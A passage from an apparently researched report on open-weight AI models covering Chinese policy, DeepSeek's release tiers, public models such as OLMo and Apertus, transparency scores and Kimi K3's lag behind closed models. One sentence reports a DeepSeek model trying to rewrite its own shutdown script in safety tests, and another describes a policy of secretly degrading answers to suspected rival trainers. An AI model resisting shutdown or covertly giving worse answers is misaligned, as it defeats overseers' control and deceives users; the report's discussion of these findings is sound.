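China's government supported open source well before the American chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace this support to a 2015 plan for the internet economy. The five-year plan that began in 2021 encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data, and the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. The controls therefore seem to have strengthened an existing policy. It is unclear whether that policy caused the open releases, since ByteDance and, for years, Baidu kept their main models closed under the same plans.

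The state has also paid for infrastructure. It has planned eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, mostly to move work from the crowded east to the centre and west. This can make computing cheaper for both open and closed developers. AI Proem argues that the government wants AI throughout the economy and does not much care whether the models are open, so the choice to release open weights is "market-driven, not state-driven".

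That was a reasonable view in July 2025, but the government has since taken a clearer position. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave a speech calling on countries to encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes the speech as part of a diplomatic campaign. China also launched an international AI organisation at the conference and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". Models that poorer countries can download and adapt make that promise more convincing.

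Interconnects treats Xi's speech as a direct commitment to open-source AI and a sign that Beijing does not think current models are very dangerous. Webster is more cautious. Xi's next point was about security and control, and he also called for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, so it may cover more than model weights. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

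Reports from before and after the speech support this view. Earlier that July, three people told Reuters that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that the talks covered unreleased models too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks partly to concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Shen (2026) quotes the researcher Mark Witzke, who thought China might decide that models with similar abilities were too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

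In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said foreigners could still use Chinese models without restriction through websites, apps and hosted services. The account said the controls would apply when a company transferred the model itself abroad or licensed it for use there. It added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed a registration process for releasing models openly.

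These rules could make closed models more attractive even if officials approve every application. Companies would need export approval to publish a model's weights but not to host the model, so publishing would involve paperwork, delay and some risk of refusal. This would be the opposite of what Xi seemed to promise in his speech. The effect might be small if registration is routine, and Beijing has approved at least two companies.

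DeepSeek has meanwhile set limits of its own. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), writing for Yicai, explains that DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers for each of these risks:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests.
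- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. It needs further analysis, and an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of its weights.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a comfortable margin below its limits for unacceptable risk.

DeepSeek will approve hosted and downloadable versions separately, and will test models meant for download without the filters that protect its hosted service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without such filters and in 12% with them.

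The first two tiers amount to a test of marginal risk and have the same weakness as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. For example, a stronger release from Moonshot could move a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1, where it would face fewer checks. The policy is also voluntary, and DeepSeek staff make up most of the committee, with outside experts joining when necessary.

### Whether one government makes the field less diverse

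China's developers have made different choices about release. ByteDance kept its main models closed, Baidu switched to open release, Moonshot has continued to publish its flagships, and Alibaba published one flagship but withheld the next. If the government had made these decisions, they would probably have been more alike. The developers are not completely independent, since Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of the start-ups. But the investors do not seem to control release decisions, because those start-ups publish strong models that compete with the investors' own.

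A government that lets companies decide whether to release their models can still forbid a release. Suppose, as before, that each laboratory has a 20% chance of wanting to publish its best model and decides independently. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one wants to publish is 89%. If there is also a 30% chance that the government bans all such releases, the chance of an open model falls to about 62%. Adding more laboratories can never raise it above 70%, because a ban would stop all of them.

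Beijing has mostly left release decisions to the companies so far, so it seems fair to call China's field diversified when explaining past releases. The description fits less well for future models that Beijing considers dangerous, because one government decision might in effect bind ten laboratories. The United States also has several independent laboratories and a government that could restrict releases, so the two countries differ in degree.

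China fits the idea that competition among many laboratories makes openness more likely. It fits less well with the idea that firms need other profitable businesses to release models openly, because its start-ups, which mostly sell access to their models, have been more open with their best models than Alibaba or ByteDance. Public funding explains little of this openness, since state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have concentrated on tools, data and testing rather than on the leading models.

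The main alternative explanation for open release is that Chinese labs were behind. They had fewer users, less money and weaker models than the American leaders, and each of these would have left them with less to lose by releasing their models, even if China had had only two labs. If so, they should become more closed as they catch up. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly even though it came close to the best American models.

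## Publicly funded and nonprofit models: BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus

A government or charity that pays for a model does not need to earn the money back, so it has little commercial reason for secrecy. Three such projects, BLOOM in France, OLMo at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and Apertus in Switzerland, have published much more about their models than Meta or Alibaba. Unlike OpenAI, none of them switched to closed models. But all three trailed the best commercial models of their time. BLOOM never had a successor, and OLMo's main funder now seems to prefer applied research.

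### BLOOM

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, began in 2021 after France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, granted it about €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered to take part, with 38 countries represented. Hundreds contributed directly, including linguists, lawyers and anthropologists as well as programmers.

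BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience also released the code, much of the training data and some intermediate versions of the model. The licence bans certain harmful uses, so BLOOM does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use a model for any purpose.

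Le Scao and colleagues found BLOOM competitive on many tests, but GPT-3 was already two years old, and newer research had made BLOOM's design outdated. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's main training run began, DeepMind reported that developers make the best use of their computing power by training on about 20 tokens of text per weight, whereas BLOOM used about two. BigScience had planned to last only about a year, and it never trained a second version.

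### OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It published the first OLMo in early 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, with 7 to 32 billion weights, as competitive with open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

In late 2025, Ai2 released OLMo 3 with its weights, training data, code, training logs and every intermediate version, so researchers can trace the model's reasoning back to the documents it learned from. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues estimate in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the 32-billion-weight version cost about $2.75 million, the price of using 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip per hour.

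This figure leaves out salaries and most of the earlier research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that was true of OLMo 3, all the computing behind it would have cost about $15 million.

### Apertus

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They published the weights, data, code and intermediate versions under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger of the two models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training because they wanted the model to comply with the law (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

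Ettinger and colleagues tested OLMo and Apertus against commercial open-weight models. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU (many subjects) | PopQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | 70.9 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 30.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 22.9 | 39.0 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
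| OLMo 2 32B | 0.9 | 10.6 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 9.7 | 70.2 | 33.6 |

OLMo 3.1, a version of OLMo 3 with extra training, performs close to Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba trained on about six times as much text. But Qwen 3 32B was a mid-sized model released in April 2025, so matching it in December did not put Ai2 near the frontier. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert, who worked on OLMo before leaving Ai2 in 2026, calls the institute's work influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size.

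Apertus scored below OLMo 2 on all 16 tests in the full comparison, although its training took roughly five times as much computing power. This may be partly because Apertus covers many languages while most of the tests are in English. A Romansh speaker might reasonably prefer Apertus. Even so, the result shows that a large public supercomputer is not enough to produce a strong general-purpose model.

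### How much computing a frontier model needs

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Closed developers rarely publish the figures this formula needs, but Meta did for the largest Llama 3.1, which nearly matched the best closed models in July 2024:

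OLMo 3: 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

Llama 3.1: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 therefore took about 36 times as many operations as OLMo 3. The same formula gives about 3.9 × 10^23 for BLOOM, slightly more than for GPT-3, and 6.3 × 10^24 for Apertus, about a sixth of Llama 3.1's total. Frontier training runs have also grown since 2024. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, would take about 95 times as many operations as OLMo 3.

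A training run the size of Llama 3.1's would cost about $100 million at OLMo 3's cost per operation. If exploratory work made up 82% of the total, the whole project would cost about $550 million. Ai2's main backer is a foundation with $3.1 billion, which would have $155 million a year for all its causes if it gave away 5% annually. A foundation of this size could not pay for such a model every year, but a large government could.

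DeepSeek's V3 suggests that the ratio of 36 is not a fixed barrier. It was among the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, yet only 37 billion of its weights are active at any moment, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly half as many as for Apertus. Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million for the chip time, which is only about twice the cost of OLMo 3. DeepSeek's advantage probably came from experiments and staff that this figure does not cover.

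### Paying to run and maintain models

After a model is published, someone still has to pay to run it on expensive chips, adapt it to new uses, and collect the feedback that could improve the next version. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-source AI therefore needs public institutions to pay for running and maintaining models as well as training them. Ordinary open-source software could do without such funding because most people can run it on a computer they already own. They compare open models to a library whose books are free, but which is so large that readers have to pay a guide to find one.

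Some public services already host open models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, pools donated computing power from several countries and is the main host for Apertus. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers use shared machines to examine and change the internal workings of open-weight models.

One objection to public hosting is that companies already host open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that this access may not last, citing Alibaba's withdrawal of the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Their reply is weaker for popular models with permissive licences, because users can switch to another host. Public hosting makes more sense for models with few paying customers, and for access that companies have little reason to sell, such as looking inside a model while it runs.

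Another objection is that few people would use the public models. In January 2026, Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while OLMo 3 7B had 170,000. But CLAP, a model that connects sound with text, had 14 million. Its developer, the nonprofit LAION, trained its models on public supercomputers. Public money may therefore achieve more in specialised fields, where companies spend less, than in general-purpose language models.

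Tan and colleagues also respond to the worry that governments manage technology badly, citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These are good examples of public engineering, but none had to keep up with commercial rivals releasing a better version every few months.

### Konwinski's case for a research commons

In his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is more concerned with who can do research at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he thinks these dangers have made people too ready to accept that a few companies should control the technology. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism,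 but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

He proposes a "research commons" that would give leading scientists from different institutions frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He also argues that it would make AI safer, because more people could find mistakes.

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, since a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars. He hopes that having less money would push researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook. DeepSeek's efficient training methods give this some support, though DeepSeek was not short of money. The commons could also do valuable safety research without building the best model, but it would then need companies to let it study theirs,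 and Konwinski does not explain why they would agree.

He also points to the internet, which stayed open because its designers chose shared technical standards over systems that one company controlled. But a standard can last for decades and costs almost nothing to copy, while a language model can be out of date within a year. OLMo 3.1 has the same number of weights as OLMo 2, and their main training runs took similar amounts of computing. Yet the score on AIME 2025 rose from 0.9 to 78.1 in about nine months, mostly because Ai2 had learned to train its models to reason step by step. A funder that paid for a single model in early 2025 would have had an outdated one by the end of the year, at least in mathematics. The commons would therefore need a budget every year and would have to keep the people who know how to spend it.

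### Staff and funding at Ai2

Ai2 has struggled to keep such people. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced in March 2026 that he was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the news site GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that it was very hard for a nonprofit. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, along with OLMo's co-leader, Hanna Hajishirzi, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that understand images. Lambert left later in the year, though not for a closed laboratory. He wrote that high pay was drawing scientists into industry, and he thought that fully open methods for post-training, the stage that turns a basic model into a useful assistant, were falling further behind.

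Microsoft could offer much larger computers as well as money, and Ai2's own funding had become less certain. GeekWire's sources said the Allen foundation was moving from general annual funding to grants for specific proposals, and they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over new open models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its plans.

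A funder that needs no revenue can therefore lose interest in a model for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The programme would then probably shrink but stay open. Ai2 still publishes its work, but much of its recent output is for science, climate and robotics. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving it about $5 million and a further $1.8 million in cloud credits to build an open climate model. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, for researchers studying how models learn. These models are useful for science but do not compete with Qwen or Kimi.

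Ai2 is still pursuing larger models. It has $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open scientific AI, and the computing cluster funded by this money began operating in May 2026. In October Ai2 published new software for training large models. At least one member of the original OLMo team, Iz Beltagy, has returned.

### The Genesis initiative and other public programmes

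The US Department of Energy launched its Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026. The department plans a series of open-weight models for fields such as fusion, biology and materials science (Department of Energy, 2026). It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, an American start-up.

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for choosing open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, adapt it to a narrow field, or keep exactly the same version for years. This last need partly answers the objection that models age quickly, because a scientist repeating an old experiment may need the old model.

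The Department of Energy plans to release the weights, a technical report, and examples of the scientific tasks used in the project. It does not promise to publish the training data, so the model may be less open than OLMo or Apertus. Universities, companies and laboratories can offer data, tests and expertise, and each contributor specifies how others may handle its material. The first deadline for training data was one week after the launch, with further rounds every three months (Department of Energy, 2026).

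The Department of Energy has not published a separate budget for the initiative. Its call for applications, *The Genesis Mission*, offered about $294 million for AI across science and energy, not specifically for open models. By October the wider mission had selected 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Some of this money may have come at the expense of other research, though the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

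Europe has put more computing power into a project with stronger commitments to openness. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. That is about seven times what OLMo 3 used, although the chips differ. Tan and colleagues, one of whom receives funding from the project, call the quality of Europe's public models "unremarkable" compared with model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They think earlier European programmes spread their computing power too thinly by funding separate models in many languages.

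| Programme | Money or computing committed | What it publishes or plans to publish | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Open Models (US) | No separate budget published | Weights, technical report, example tasks | Genesis-Science-1 announced, with no test results |
| Ai2's open scientific AI project (US) | About $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia | Weights, data, code and intermediate versions | A working cluster and several research models |
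| OpenEuroLLM (Europe) | More than 10 million chip-hours | Fully open models | Many small models for comparison |

Two of these programmes depend on companies. Nvidia provides half the money for Ai2's project and has a commercial reason to, since the cluster runs on its chips. The Department of Energy depends on its partner even more. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) explains that Arcee will secure the computing power and train the model, while the national laboratories supply data and judge the results. The government may therefore get an open model without paying the full cost of training it, but only while Arcee can afford to give models away.

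## What developers disclose about their models

A developer can release a model's weights without explaining how it built the model, as Mistral did with Mixtral, or do the reverse, as DeepMind did with Gopher. The most thorough attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model.) The index scores companies out of 100, and only one point is for open weights.

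### How the Index works

For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models. There are 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 cover how the company built the model, including its data, computing power, methods and costs.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its design, its test results and how the company released it.
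- 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

Every point counts equally, so a company earns as much for publishing the terms of its bug bounty program as for disclosing how much computing power it used.

The transparency index has gathered its information differently in each edition. In 2023 the researchers used information companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and the average company released new information on about 17 indicators. They asked again in 2025, but the share that agreed fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. Seven companies wrote reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, using public documents and an AI agent that looked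 for anything they had missed.

Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could also dispute their scores or add information. This raised the average score by almost 10 points and raised the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering the researchers.

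The Index covers only companies, so it excludes OLMo and Apertus, which would do very well on the questions about data. Nvidia declined to take part, and Z.ai did not reply.

### The fall from 58 to 40

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

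These figures exaggerate the change. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed, and in 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Some requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other requirements became easier, since a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data. It is hard to say what the 2024 average would have been under the new rules.

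The set of companies also changed. The four that the Index scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image company Midjourney) averaged only 21.5. Based on the published scores, the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. This fall of about 6 points is roughly a third of the headline fall, and it still includes the effect of the new indicators.

Better evidence comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company disclosed this information. Meta had said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had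 written a detailed one for Llama 2.

Meta became more secretive about its models roughly a year before it withheld the weights of a flagship model, Muse Spark. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-3's weights three years before it kept GPT-4's methods secret.

Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. The Index scored the company on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and on Medium 3, a closed model, in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report only in 2024. Its points for explaining how it built the model fell from 15 to zero, too large a drop for changes in the indicators alone to explain. But it might have kept some of those points if it had written a report in 2025.

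No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that companies chose as flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) provides newer evidence on one important item, the computing power used for training. It charts the leading models over time and finds that no company has published a figure for any of them. Almost none of the past year's models have even a rough outside estimate, and such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30.

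Knowing how much computing power developers use to train their models would help predict how fast AI will improve. If progress comes mostly from using more chips, the time it takes to build factories and power stations will limit its pace. If it comes mostly from better methods, it could go much faster. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their totals immediately, because they already calculate them for regulators. Google told the Index that it withholds the total because rivals could combine it with details of a model's design and data to work out how Google trained the model. That is a fair objection to publishing all three, but a much weaker objection to publishing the total alone.

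### Open weights with little disclosure

Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition had open-weight flagships: IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Their average score was 50, compared with 35 for the eight companies with closed flagships. But IBM's high score raised the open average considerably. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, below the closed median of 37. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba ranked eighth, ninth and tenth overall.

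The totals also hide large differences in what companies disclose. This table gives the percentage of available points that some companies earned in five areas.

| Company | Flagship | Total score | Sources of data | Computing power | Model design | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 58% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 86% |
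| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 29% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 17% | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did well at disclosing their models' design, but they disclosed much less about their data and training. Disclosing the design takes little extra effort for a company that publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can see its size and most of its architecture.

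OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than DeepSeek about risks, testing and monitoring, and both had higher total scores. DeepSeek disclosed more about how it built its model, earning at least 7 of the 34 points in that area, compared with no more than 3 each for OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer or regulator might find information about risks and monitoring more useful than a description of the architecture, but an engineer trying to build a similar model would prefer what DeepSeek discloses.

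The low Chinese scores may also reflect who wrote the reports. Companies whose reports the researchers wrote scored about half as much as those that wrote their own, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek wrote one. The gap was widest on how companies built their models, where only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point on 59% of the indicators. The researchers searched separately in Chinese, and DeepSeek commented on its first scores, but neither step could make up for information that a company had never published.

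Wan and colleagues checked whether the companies that did not write reports were also less open in general. They looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as code or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

### Technical reports and paper counts

The Index can also miss the detail in Chinese companies' technical reports. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts seven foundational papers by DeepSeek, with 356 authors in total. The latest, on its V4 model, came out in April 2026. DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate how much computing its training took, which nobody could do for GPT-4 from OpenAI's report.

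A yes-or-no indicator does not capture partial disclosure well. Only IBM and Writer earned the point for disclosing the computing power used in the final training run. DeepSeek missed that point for R1 but earned points for disclosing the training time, the type and number of chips, who owned them, and how it divided computing power between its teams. Its score of 32 probably understates how much another laboratory could learn from it. The score does reflect how little outsiders know about the training data, because DeepSeek's reports are much more informative about its methods than about its data sources.

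A preprint from July 2026 counted research papers by AI start-ups worth at least $1 billion. It found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones, though OpenAI had the most citations in total. The sample left out established companies such as Google but included Waymo, which makes driverless cars, and Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition. The national difference may therefore have little to do with language models.

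The preprint also left out blog posts, code and weights. A company would get no credit for publishing a frontier model with its training code and a long explanation on its website, but it would for publishing a minor paper on another subject. Citation counts build up over many years, so OpenAI can lead because of papers from when it still described its models in detail, even though it earned no points for model design in the 2025 Index.

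### Whether concentration explains secrecy

Some answers to the Index fit Fletcher and Khan's argument that developers in a small, closely connected field came to treat the model as an asset to protect. Anthropic declined to give information on 27 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". But a company in a crowded field would have the same reason to keep secrets, and perhaps a stronger one.

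Fletcher and Khan suggest that staff carry habits from one laboratory to another, which could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, disclose similar things. Anthropic earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned. But DeepSeek also earned 23 of the 26 points that Alibaba earned, although the two have different owners and sources of money. Their similarity could come from shared national customs or from the researchers having written both reports, so close ties between laboratories are not the only thing that can make disclosures similar.

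Who a company sells to seems to matter more. The four that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, and the other nine averaged 29. All four wrote their own reports, which helped, but Google, OpenAI and Meta did too and averaged only 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their products. A bank, for example, may want to know whether a supplier trained its model on pirated books.

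The six established firms averaged 41, and the seven start-ups averaged 40. The researchers count xAI as established because of its link to the social network X. These averages give no sign that a profitable main business makes a company more willing to explain how it trained its models.

Developers probably withhold information partly because it is valuable. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion weights cost $10 million in total, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, while frontier developers spend billions. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. This would fit Habibi's argument about a developer's lead if that argument applied to methods as well as weights. Companies also have a legal reason to hide their data, because authors and publishers are suing several of them over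 copyright.

The scores for how companies build their models are the most relevant of these measures to the claim about concentration, because they cover what a rival would want to know. But they cannot settle the claim, since the 2025 edition includes nine American companies and only two Chinese ones. The overall average is less useful because it can change when companies rewrite their usage policies. Paper counts have almost no bearing on the claim, because a company can publish hundreds of papers without disclosing the methods behind its best model.

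## Kimi K3 and the measured gap between open and closed models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and began selling access to it on 16 July 2026, promising to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the weights came out on 27 July. Kimi K3 came closer to the best closed models than any open-weight model since DeepSeek's R1.

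Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind closed models range from about two months to ten. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. It affects how long a closed developer can charge extra for its best model, and so perhaps how much investors will pay for the next one.

### K3's test results

When K3 launched, Interconnects listed it second on the Vals AI index and third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It was first on Frontend Code Arena, where people vote on websites without knowing which model built them. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reported that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use than either.

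The gap varied a lot by type of work. In the results Mozilla collected, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and Sol scored 88.8. On FrontierSWE, which uses real software problems, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6. Fable 5 had its largest lead in professional work such as reports and analysis, at 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With that lead, judges should prefer Fable 5's work in about 63 of every 100 comparisons.

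Vendors ran most of these tests, and the conditions were unequal. Moonshot often tested K3 inside its own programming tool, which may have raised its scores. On one long programming test, Fable 5's service used a fallback instead of the full model on 35% of tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Customers would get the same fallbacks, so the result is a fairer measure of the product than of what Anthropic's model can do.

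### The licence and the cost of running K3

Moonshot AI lets anyone use, alter and sell K3 without paying for it, on two main conditions. Very large products must display the model's name. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Purely internal use is exempt from both. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only the first condition (Willison, 2026).

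The blog Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects) calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Outlook Business reported that by August Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies. Unlike the firm in Habibi's theory, Moonshot found a way to keep some of its fees after release, which makes its decision to publish less surprising.

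The licence matters more because K3 is hard for customers to run themselves. The download is 1.56 terabytes. K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models. With the older B200 chips, it needs at least 16. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service.

Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran K3 for $64 an hour at its spare-capacity price. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output. Matching that price at $64 an hour would require producing about 4.3 million tokens an hour, or nearly 1,200 a second, day and night. Counting Moonshot's charge for input would lower the figure somewhat. The fastest speed vLLM reported for a single user was 370 tokens a second, on 16 newer chips. Running K3 privately therefore saves money only for an organisation with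 many people using it at once, though a hospital or a bank might pay more to keep its data in-house.

### How to calculate a lag

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = date the open weights came out − release date of that closed model

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, after deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working attacks on software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

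Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was

4 November − 1 September = 64 days

On 3 December Raschka gave a second figure, 93 days. No open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro since the first figure, so the best open score was 29 days older. The lag rises by one day every day and drops suddenly when a better open-weight model comes out, so two people can honestly report very different lags a week apart.

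Moonshot's release schedule accounts for 12 of the 64 days, because customers could already rent K3.1 Pro in October. For customers who only want to rent a model, the lag was 52 days.

Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, so a customer who will not use a Chinese model faces a lag of about six months.

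All these figures describe the past. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 on the same index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, and calculations of this kind cannot predict how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

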